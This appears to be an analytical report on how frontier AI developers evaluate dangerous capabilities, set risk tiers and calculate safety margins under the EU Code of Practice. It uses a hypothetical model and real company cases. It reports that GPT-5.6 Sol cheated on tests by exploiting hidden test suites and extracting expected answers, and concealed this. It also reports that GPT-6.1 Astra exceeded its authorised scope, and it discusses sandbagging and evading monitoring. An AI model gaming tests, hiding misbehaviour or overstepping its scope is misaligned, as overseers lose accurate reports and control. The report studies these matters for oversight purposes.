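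GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected this and told METR. In its evaluation of the model, METR found this reassuring, reasoning that OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This argument works only while the misbehaviour is easy to see. METR acknowledged that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

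### Faulty items, contamination and cheating

Test items can be wrong, which usually lowers a good model's score because correct answers are counted as mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had test cases that reject correct solutions. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them.

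*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has the opposite effect. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems. To avoid contamination, Emmerson and colleagues scored only reworded or expanded versions of their benchmark items. But in a blind check, about one in six of the sampled rewrites no longer tested the same harm.

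These errors can hide each other. Suppose Heron can solve half the tasks in a set of 100. If 20 tasks have faulty checks that reject every answer and Heron has memorised the answers to another 10, it solves 35 of the remaining 70 and scores 45%. That is close to its true rate of 50%, even though 30 of the tasks did not measure its ability.

Test scores are easier to inflate when a test has few items and its topics are public. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' time horizons lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its model's score by training on similar material, even inadvertently. One reader replied that the time-horizon trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on other datasets. This is good support for the trend, but weak support for the individual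 model scores needed for release decisions.

How evaluators treat cheating can affect a result more than any of these errors. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

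| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Predicted success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 36% |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 78% |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Over 93% |

As an illustration, the last column applies the time-horizon formula, with β = 1, to a task as long as AISI's simulated network attack. Based on the same runs, the model looks either unlikely or almost certain to finish such a task, depending on which of the three horizons is used. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

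Evaluators can count a run in which the model cheats as a failure, count it as a success, or exclude it, but none of these is right for every purpose. Counting it as a failure makes sense if evaluators want to know whether a model can do the assigned work within the rules. But in a cyber assessment, breaking into a hidden test suite is itself a relevant skill, so a developer that recorded only a failure would discard evidence of the ability it was testing for. Counting the run as a success credits the model with software it never built. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

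METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because it believed the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks. That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared, and it assumed that progress had not suddenly accelerated beyond the long-term trend in capabilities.

### Differences from the real setting and later changes

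Capability also varies greatly with the kind of task. METR (2026) noted that its method gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. If Heron had a four-hour horizon on command-line work, its horizon at the same ratio would be about two and a half to six minutes on tasks that require clicking through a program's windows. A hospital system with only a graphical interface might be much safer from Heron than the software tests suggest. The ratio comes from earlier models and may have changed.

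In other ways, the real setting is easier than the test. A human accomplice can correct Heron's mistakes, supply a stolen password or operate a program that Heron can't. Testers usually run the model alone, so a developer whose scenario involves a criminal group should also test people working with the model.

The fifth premise, that nothing changes after the test, eventually fails for almost every commercial model. METR's approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of how to reuse an older finding. METR had previously found that incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves beyond human control. Before applying this finding to the new model, METR looked for changes in affordances, architecture and training incentives that might affect the risk. It also estimated the new model's time horizon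 at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

Heron's developer should record the tools, token budget and software used in the test, so that it can tell when a new configuration goes beyond what it tested. It must also watch for outside developments, such as a better scaffold from another company, that could make the test result outdated.

### Do tests overstate the danger?

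Some critics, such as Witkin and Naam, worry more that tests overstate risk than that they understate it, and METR's account partly supports them. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work. It also thinks its estimates of how long the tasks take humans are probably too high, because the people it pays know less about each task than professionals who do similar work every day. Both problems make a model look more useful than it would be in practice. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also supports the critics' concern, since models that beat experts on question sets gave beginners no clear advantage in laboratory work.

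A developer needs to know whether each error overstates or understates risk before it can correct a result. The usual directions and some checks follow.

| Source of error | Usual effect on measured ability | A check the developer can run |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Increase effort and see whether the score keeps rising |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Fine-tune on similar tasks and compare with earlier checkpoints |
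| Test too easy for the model | Too low | Add harder tasks until the model fails a good share of them |
| Items that reject correct answers | Too low | Have experts review the failed runs |
| Contamination | Too high | Write new items and keep them private |
| Cheating counted as success | Too high | Read the successful runs |
| Tasks cleaner than real operations | Too high | Add active defenders, unclear goals and missing information |

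The critics are right that a high score alone doesn't establish a high risk. An attack on a hospital also requires a motive, a way in and defenders who fail to react, and no test of Heron measures these. Their argument is weaker where attackers can choose their tasks. Unlike an office worker, who has to deal with whatever comes up, a ransom group can look for the hospital whose network most resembles the practice range, and it needs to succeed only once.

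There is also no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out. Heron's original estimate used a 20% chance of a working exploit, which means that Heron without safeguards adds €15 million a year in expected harm. If the true chance is 10%, it adds €5 million a year, and if the true chance is 35%, it adds €30 million.

The two errors also have different consequences. If the tests overstated Heron's ability, security firms would go without a useful tool for a while, and the developer could loosen the controls after better tests. If the tests understated it, the developer would probably find out from an incident. That justifies more effort to prevent understatement, but a developer that ignored overstatement would eventually restrict harmless models and give its staff a reason to stop trusting the tests.

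## Risk tiers and the decision whether a risk is acceptable

Even with perfectly accurate test results, Heron's developer needs a limit to compare them with before it can decide whether to release the model. Under the Code, that limit is normally a *risk tier*, a measurable level of capability or risk, set in advance, that the developer ties to a decision or a safeguard.

### Scores, abilities and harm

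Company documents often use the word "threshold" for limits on quite different things. For Heron's attack on a hospital network, they might look like this:

| Limit | What it limits | Example for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cut-off | A test score | Completes 20 of 32 steps of a practice attack in at least one run out of ten |
| Capability threshold | An ability | Can take over a small, weakly defended hospital network without human help |
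| Risk threshold | Expected harm | Adds more than €10 million a year |

The tester observes only the score. The developer needs the premises about coverage, elicitation and realism discussed above to infer the model's ability from that score. It then needs a threat model, describing who would attack, how often and with what result, to infer the harm from the ability. A precise cut-off does not help if either inference is wrong.

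Measure 4.1 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires the developer to set measurable tiers for each specified risk. The developer must define them in terms of capabilities, may add propensities or risk estimates, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A tier in the Code's sense is therefore a capability threshold that stands in for a level of risk. In its Framework, the developer must also outline the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

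The Code does not require a risk threshold. But the developer has to justify how its tiers keep the risks acceptable, which is hard without some idea of how much harm is too much.

### Estimating the harm

Risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, means setting out the pathways by which a scenario could lead to harm. Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the harm's probability and severity. Consider an attack that rarely succeeds but does enormous damage, again with invented figures. Criminals make 100 attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each success causes €1 billion of harm. Without the model, the expected loss is

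100 × 0.001 × €1 billion = €100 million a year.

If the model doubles the chance of success to 0.2%, it raises the expected loss by €100 million a year, to €200 million.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | Incident records, and judgement about how many more people would try with the model's help |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | Incident records and expert judgement |
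| Effect of the model | Doubles the chance | Evaluations, including uplift trials, and judgement about how well they carry over to real attackers |
| Harm per success | €1 billion | Past losses and expert judgement |

Evaluations mainly inform the doubling. For rare events, incident records don't determine the other inputs either. At a 0.1% success rate, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 attempts over ten years fail (0.999^1,000). At 0.01%, the chance is 90%. Ten years without a success is therefore compatible with both rates, but the model adds €100 million a year at the higher rate and €10 million at the lower one.

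Suppose that the estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate without the model and the harm per success could each be three times too high or too low. If all three errors go in the same direction, the true added loss could be as little as €3.7 million or as much as €2.7 billion, compared with the central estimate of €100 million. If the errors are independent and each factor of three is a 95% range, the combined factor is 3^√3, or about 6.7, which gives a range from €15 million to €670 million. Better evaluations alone would leave most of this uncertainty in place. If they showed that the model raised the chance of success by half instead of doubling it, the central estimate would fall to €50 million, a change of a factor of two.

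Comparisons between risk estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves, because the shared inputs cancel out. A safeguard that removes 90% of the model's effect on success also removes 90% of the added loss, whether criminals make 30 attempts a year or 300. These estimates are therefore more useful for choosing between safeguards than for showing that a risk is below a fixed limit.

An average can also obscure the outcomes people most want to avoid. In this example, the chance of at least one €1 billion disaster in a given year rises from 9.5% to 18%. A government might tolerate an extra €100 million a year in small thefts but refuse to accept this increase in the chance of a disaster.

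Developers publish far less than a full calculation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code, defines systemic risks to include those of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. This definition sets a severity but no probability. OpenAI estimates both for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but expresses them as tiers where practicable. Anthropic says its new Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. Neither company's policy gives a figure for expected harm above which the company would stop, and neither do the acceptance rules in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

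Researchers have had more success measuring single inputs, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but their measurements are imprecise. If the calculation above used that trial's interval, the model's contribution would range from a saving of €26 million a year to an added loss of €162 million a year.

### The companies' tiers

The table compares the tiers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, with those in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks. Google's framework dates from April and also covers Google DeepMind's models.

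| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons; replacing scarce experts in developing novel ones | Tier 2: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Tier 3: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or producing one without human help | Tracked and critical levels |
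| Cyber offence | None | Tier 2: automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Tier 3: unaided discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems | Critical level |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None set out | Critical level |
| Loss of control and automated research | AI systems able to sabotage high-stakes work; automated or dramatically faster research | Three tiers of autonomy and ability to evade monitoring | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness; critical levels for machine-learning research |

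Google defines a *critical capability level* as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. In April 2026 it added lower *tracked* levels for significant but less severe risks. Its evaluation cut-offs are separate "alert thresholds", meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. OpenAI also fixes scores in advance, but it treats a high score as a sign that the model may have reached a tier, then decides whether it has by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier because it couldn't rule that out.

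The Code requires tiers for all four specified risks, including cyber offence and manipulation, but the companies' public documents have gaps. Anthropic's policy has no tier for cyber offence, even though its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. The company says it covers legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, so its Framework under the Code may contain such a tier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release suits that risk better than testing beforehand, which may be true of influence campaigns.

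OpenAI's Astra appears to have reached Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the public summary, although the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, as the company set it out in August, and OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had met that threshold. The unpublished Framework may contain a higher tier. If it doesn't, OpenAI has no limit against which to judge a more capable successor.

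### How measurable are the tiers?

Two of Anthropic's findings in 2026 show how much judgement a "measurable" tier can leave to the developer.

The novel-weapons tier, CB-2, concerns well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the tier if it lets such a team develop and deploy a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

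These statements are compatible, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist. Suppose that teams complete a harmless stand-in task 10% of the time alone, 25% of the time with the model and 40% of the time with a specialist. The model then closes half the gap:

(25 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 50%.

Anthropic's definition of CB-2 doesn't specify how much of the gap the model must close, whether half or nearly all of it. A trial like this would be possible, but there are so few specialists to recruit that it would be small and its estimate would have a wide uncertainty interval. Because researchers could measure only part of what CB-2 describes, and the definition sets no threshold, the decision that a model has reached the tier depends on Anthropic's judgement.

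The finding changes Anthropic's own safeguards less than the tier's seriousness suggests. The company already plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, a package of misuse filters, access controls and security measures, for the lower weapons tier. For CB-2, it would cover more uses with protections at least as strong and develop policy recommendations on the most worrying threats. It includes much tougher security, enough to make theft by well-resourced attackers unlikely, only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

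Anthropic considers the tier for automated research reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Acceleration is dramatic if progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI contributions, and AI's own work is plausibly a substantial cause. If better algorithms and more compute together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

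In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Given an agreed index of capability, anyone can check the overall pace of progress, but nobody can observe how fast it would have been without AI. If an index still rises by 10 points a year, as it used to, but would now rise by only 5 without AI, then AI has doubled the rate, yet the model has not reached the tier. Anthropic settled this case explicitly in its July revision, reasoning that a steady trend may well continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a tier meant to catch runaway progress, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without reaching the tier.

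A tier that depends on a sustained rate of progress also takes time to confirm. If Anthropic needs six months of data to confirm a doubling, its models will have made a year's normal progress by then. It can act earlier if it expects an acceleration, but then it has to rely more on judgement. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the tier required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and in July it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

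One remedy would be to write a test and a score into each tier. Anthropic gave up such fixed evaluations in 2024 because predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. A workable compromise would let the developer choose new tests for each assessment but require it to record, before running them, which scores would decide the tier. The developer could still depart from these cut-offs but would have to explain why.

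### Proceeding only if the risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If Heron's developer accepted up to €10 million a year for any one risk, three risks of €9 million each would all pass, but together they would total €27 million a year.

The companies' own rules are looser than Measure 4.2 for models that they have not released externally. Under Google's framework, a model that has reached a misuse tier needs adequate deployment safeguards only before external release. Until then, Google's staff may continue to develop and use the model without them if they have secured its parameters.

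Company policies once contained promises similar to Measure 4.2. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eight policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting development. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

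Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, three companies each have a model that would double attackers' success, and that an attacker gains nothing from using more than one. The first release adds €100 million a year to the expected loss, and the second and third add nothing. Once all three models are out, withdrawing any one of them would save nothing, so each company can truthfully report that its own marginal contribution is zero. Yet together they cause the loss, and they could prevent it only by acting jointly.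 Anthropic is therefore right that a single company's pause may achieve little. But if every company justifies its release by pointing to the others' releases, nobody has shown that the €100 million is acceptable.

Anthropic has kept some safeguards against misuse of the argument. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

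Anthropic has also kept two commitments to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Both commitments apply to models that have passed the automated-research tier, and the first also applies to models that soon will. The September finding matters because the policy does not oblige Anthropic to delay a release as long as its models remain below that tier and none is about to pass it. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it did with some training in the summer.

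Competitors' conduct also affects whether a company accepts a risk. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

Measure 4.2 has no such exception. A developer might try to write one into its acceptance criteria by arguing that harm that would happen anyway does not "stem from" its model. The AI Office would have good reason to reject that argument when the other models that could cause the harm belong to companies under the same duty, because it can require all of them to act together. The argument is stronger when the other model's parameters are already free to download and nobody can withdraw it.

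The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

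The decision shows that a frontier company will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons without a regulator ordering it to. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do under heavy commercial pressure, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. The reported reason concerned a propensity, whereas OpenAI's published tiers for loss of control mostly describe abilities. A model no more capable than its predecessor can be less acceptable if it misbehaves more often. Developers would do well to use the option in Measure 4.1 to include propensities in their tiers, at least for loss of control.

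### Should developers set their own tiers?

The argument against letting developers decide is that they profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm. A company can favour itself when it defines a tier, when it judges whether its model has reached that tier and when it rewrites the definition. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before it published its finding on Mythos 5, and revised the automated-research tier two months before the September finding. Outsiders cannot easily rule out that the company wanted a particular answer, though neither date proves that it did. In August, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as its models approached or reached the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

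Vague wording also gives a company room to interpret its own commitments. After GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High cyber threshold, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated. Fortune (2026) noted that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet that condition. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the 2025 framework is not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't state how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

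Defenders of the present arrangement reply that developers know their models best and that limits written into law go out of date. The chairs of the Code had this worry about the AI Act's fixed compute threshold. Some revisions also correct mistakes, and a company that couldn't change its tiers would have to keep applying definitions it knew to be wrong. The Code also limits developers' discretion by requiring them to justify their tiers to the AI Office and record how and why they change them.

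The developers don't defend the arrangement as permanent. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI has called for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

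The reply is convincing for evaluation cut-offs and, to a lesser extent, for capability thresholds, since both depend on technical knowledge that changes quickly. It is much weaker for the risk threshold. Heron's developer knows more than any regulator about which practice attacks its model can complete, but it has no special knowledge of what yearly chance of a hospital shutdown the public should accept. Public authorities could set that limit and let developers propose the corresponding abilities and scores. The limit would not go out of date with each new model, and a company could not change it shortly before a release.

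## Safety margins: what they cover and how to calculate them

If Heron's results fall just below a limit, its developer can't conclude that the risk is acceptable. The results may understate Heron's capabilities, and Heron may improve next month. Measure 4.1 of the Code therefore requires a *safety margin*, the distance a developer keeps between the assessed level of a risk and the level it would find unacceptable. For example, if the limit is a time horizon of 40 hours and the developer accepts results only up to 10 hours, it keeps a fourfold margin.

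### What the margin has to cover

Samwald and colleagues require the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to take three sources of uncertainty into account:

- **Changes in the source of the risk.** Heron may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because a customer writes a better scaffold for it.
- **Errors in the assessment.** The testers may not have elicited Heron's full ability, or similar assessments may have turned out wrong in the past.
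- **Failure of safeguards.** Criminals may get around Heron's filter or disable it, or the model itself may subvert it.

The Code gives no formula, minimum size or unit for the margin. One of its recitals applies the precautionary principle to risks that science can't yet fully assess, and says developers should therefore extrapolate the pace of model development when they identify risks. A margin that assumed no progress for six months would be hard to reconcile with that. Developers must also give details of the margin in the Model Report, so they can't just assert that they have one.

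METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based on the Code's third draft, calls for proportional margins where evaluations are precise enough. The developer would calibrate them to the accuracy of past evaluations and widen them for more severe risks. Where it couldn't quantify the margin, it would rely on expert judgement, cautious milestones and more work on elicitation. The August 2025 version for the final Code, also titled *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), has a shorter clause that mostly repeats the three uncertainties. METR doesn't present either version as an ideal framework, but the older one is more specific and therefore more useful to a developer that has to choose a number.

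### The factor of safety in engineering

Engineers have long used a similar idea, the *factor of safety*, which is the load at which a part fails divided by the largest load they expect it to carry. A lifting strap that breaks at 50 kilonewtons and is expected to carry at most 10 has a factor of five. Engineers can measure both numbers by pulling sample straps until the straps break and weighing the loads, and they record how much the results vary.

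A developer can roughly estimate Heron's time horizon, but nobody has found by experiment the horizon at which a model becomes able to shut down hospitals. The limit of 40 hours is a judgement, so a factor of four below it may be generous or may be no margin at all. Unlike the load on a strap, time horizons can double every few months, and attackers look for weak points.

Other industries also set numerical limits on risk, separate from the margin. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers could use a similar zone below each tier and add safeguards gradually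 as a model approaches that tier.

### Compute buffers and alert scores

Anthropic tried to build a margin into its first policy, in September 2023. It designed its tests to trigger when a model still needed about six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level, and it tested after every fourfold increase. The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of C, so that the tests trigger at C/6. If a model just misses the trigger at one test, it will have at most 4 × C/6, or two-thirds of C, by the next. Training can then continue through a further 1.5-fold increase while the evaluators work. If the tests were a sixfold increase apart, the model could already be at C by the next test.

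The remaining factor of 1.5 also had to allow for weak elicitation. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to mean that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic also planned to test every three months for improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which training compute figures might not reflect.

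This scheme's weakness was that nobody knew C. Anthropic had to guess how much more compute would make a model dangerous, without having seen such a model, in order to set a test to trigger at a sixth of that amount. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training after a test triggered unless it already had the necessary security in place, and it could write new tests if it found that the buffer was larger than intended. That is reasonable if the first tests were too strict. Changes to the policy needed board approval, but the company could still reconsider the size of its margin just when the margin had stopped a training run.

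Google's framework places the margin in the test score, so its alert thresholds have to allow for the largest plausible jump between two models. For example, in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If a developer had set its limit at an average of 20 steps and its alert at 17, Opus 4.6 would not have triggered the alert and Mythos Preview would have exceeded the limit. Opus 4.6 would have triggered an alert set at 14, but so might many models whose successors never came close to 20.

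### METR's projection

In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, then asked whether even the high end of that projection would be dangerous. It considered two threats, AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run without human control. Both can arise inside a company before a model is released, so METR projected further development as well as testing the finished model.

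The calculation had four steps:

1. METR resampled its test data many times. Each sample gave a slightly different time horizon for the model and a different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years.
2. It dated the model's ability about two months before the release, because OpenAI could already have been using similar models internally.
3. It extended each sample's growth rate into the future.
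4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR considered other ways of extrapolating and believed most would give results below 20 hours.

It then argued that even 20 hours would not be enough for either threat. At that level, models would still fail about half of 20-hour tasks and more than a fifth of day-long ones. A tenfold acceleration would also require people to spend almost no time checking the AI's work. If reviewing and correcting code takes a tenth of the time it takes to write it, researchers can't go more than ten times faster, however quickly the AI writes. METR added that agents usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks, and that the second threat would require them to operate reliably while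 others tried to stop them.

This margin has a calculated part, from 2 hours 42 minutes to between 13 and 20 hours, and an unmeasured part, from there to the level of concern. For the calculated part, METR acknowledged that it had been making such projections for only about eight months and could not rule out a break in the trend. Some of its assumptions also depended on confidential information from OpenAI, so outsiders can't fully check them.

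Later results allow a first check of the projection. By METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026, which is below the April bound. But METR's chart showed an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. This doesn't refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models, but a developer that had used the same bound for the whole industry would have set its margin too small. The Code calls for this kind of check because it requires a margin to reflect, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

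### A worked calculation

The following example is illustrative. Suppose Heron's developer sets its limit at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and will complete its next regular assessment in six months. It assumes that time horizons double every four months and that a determined user could get 1.5 times the horizon its testers measured. In six months, growth alone would multiply the horizon by 2^(6/4) = 2.83. The highest result the developer can accept today is therefore

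40 / (2.83 × 1.5) ≈ 9.4 hours.

The measurement is also uncertain, so the developer should compare this with the upper end of the confidence interval. A best estimate of 9 hours isn't reassuring if the true value could easily be 20.

METR had found a doubling time of seven months over the longer trend and four months more recently. With the seven-month doubling time, growth over half a year is 2^(6/7) = 1.81, and the highest acceptable result rises to 14.7 hours. The table applies both figures to GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours and its 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

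| Doubling time | Highest acceptable result | Best estimate, 11.3 hours | Upper end, 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 9.4 hours | Fails | Fails |
| Seven months | 14.7 hours | Passes | Fails |

Reassessing after three months instead of six would raise the limit at the faster growth rate to 15.9 hours, enough for the best estimate to pass. The upper end of the estimate would exceed the limit on any schedule, because the elicitation factor alone lowers the limit to 26.7 hours. Only a more precise measurement could change that result.

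Both assumptions need justification. The growth rate describes a series of new models, but Heron's parameters don't change between assessments. If the developer froze Heron and expected better scaffolds to add only 30% in six months, the highest acceptable result would be 40 / (1.3 × 1.5) ≈ 20.5 hours. The faster rate is appropriate when the assessment also covers the stronger models the developer is training, as METR's did.

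For the elicitation factor, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 model, gives some idea of how far testing choices can shift a result. Counting cheating runs as successes raised the model's horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, a factor of 1.3. An allowance of 1.5 based on these results would have covered either change, though probably not both together. It would have been far too small for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. Leaving out the cheating runs raised that model's horizon from 11.3 to 71 hours, a factor of more than six.

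Comparisons between models need a smaller margin. METR notes that the error in a comparison is somewhat smaller than the error in each result, because models' results are correlated. A developer that claims Heron is no more capable than an earlier model can therefore justify a narrower margin than one that claims it is below 40 hours. But METR also considers it pointless to distinguish a model 10% above the previous best from one 20% above it, so a margin of that size would be smaller than the measurement error.

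A margin in hours also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. A comfortable margin on software tasks is therefore not evidence of a comfortable margin on laboratory work, or even on every kind of software work.

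The calculation so far leaves out the failure of safeguards. For that, the developer can express the margin as expected harm. Suppose it accepts up to €10 million a year for cyber risk. In the earlier estimates, Heron added €1.5 million with working controls and €15 million without them. If q is the chance that criminals get past the controls for the whole year, the limit requires

1.5 × (1 − q) + 15 × q ≤ 10, so q ≤ 63%.

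This apparently very wide margin shrinks if the tests understated Heron's capabilities. If Heron gives criminals a 35% chance of a working exploit instead of 20%, both harm figures double, to €3 million and €30 million, and the highest acceptable value of q falls to 26%.

| Chance of a working exploit | Chance that the controls fail | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | €5.6 million |
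| 35% | 20% | €8.4 million |
| 35% | 30% | €11.1 million |

The developer could tolerate weaker controls or a more capable Heron, but not both. If separate teams check the capability margin and the safeguards, both teams could approve and the company could still exceed its limit.

### When a developer can't rule a tier out

A developer that can't estimate its errors can instead apply a tier's safeguards as a precaution if the evidence doesn't rule out that the model has reached that tier. Frontier companies have done this several times since 2025.

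| Model | Date | Tier in question | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Help with biological weapons | Anthropic applied the tier's safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Help with biological weapons | OpenAI applied the tier's safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High cyber capability | OpenAI treated the launch as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | August to September 2026 | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI tightened internal controls, then confirmed the tier and restricted access |

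METR describes the first two decisions, and a similar one by Google for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as precautionary. In each case the developer concluded that its model might have reached the tier. The Anthropic policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out encouraged such decisions, because Anthropic could still release a model with the required safeguards if it could not show that the model was far enough below the next threshold.

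The GPT-5.3-Codex decision was less consistent. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability as a precaution, but was not as cautious about autonomy. It held that the safeguards against misalignment did not apply because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. If a safeguard depends on two conditions, the developer needs a margin for both. Otherwise it can avoid the safeguard by demanding proof of the condition it has tested less.

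On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at that level. Had OpenAI waited for confirmation, staff could have spent those 25 days working with a Critical model under weaker controls. The confirmation came less than seven months after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, so a company with a model at one tier may have time for only one six-monthly update before a successor reaches the next.

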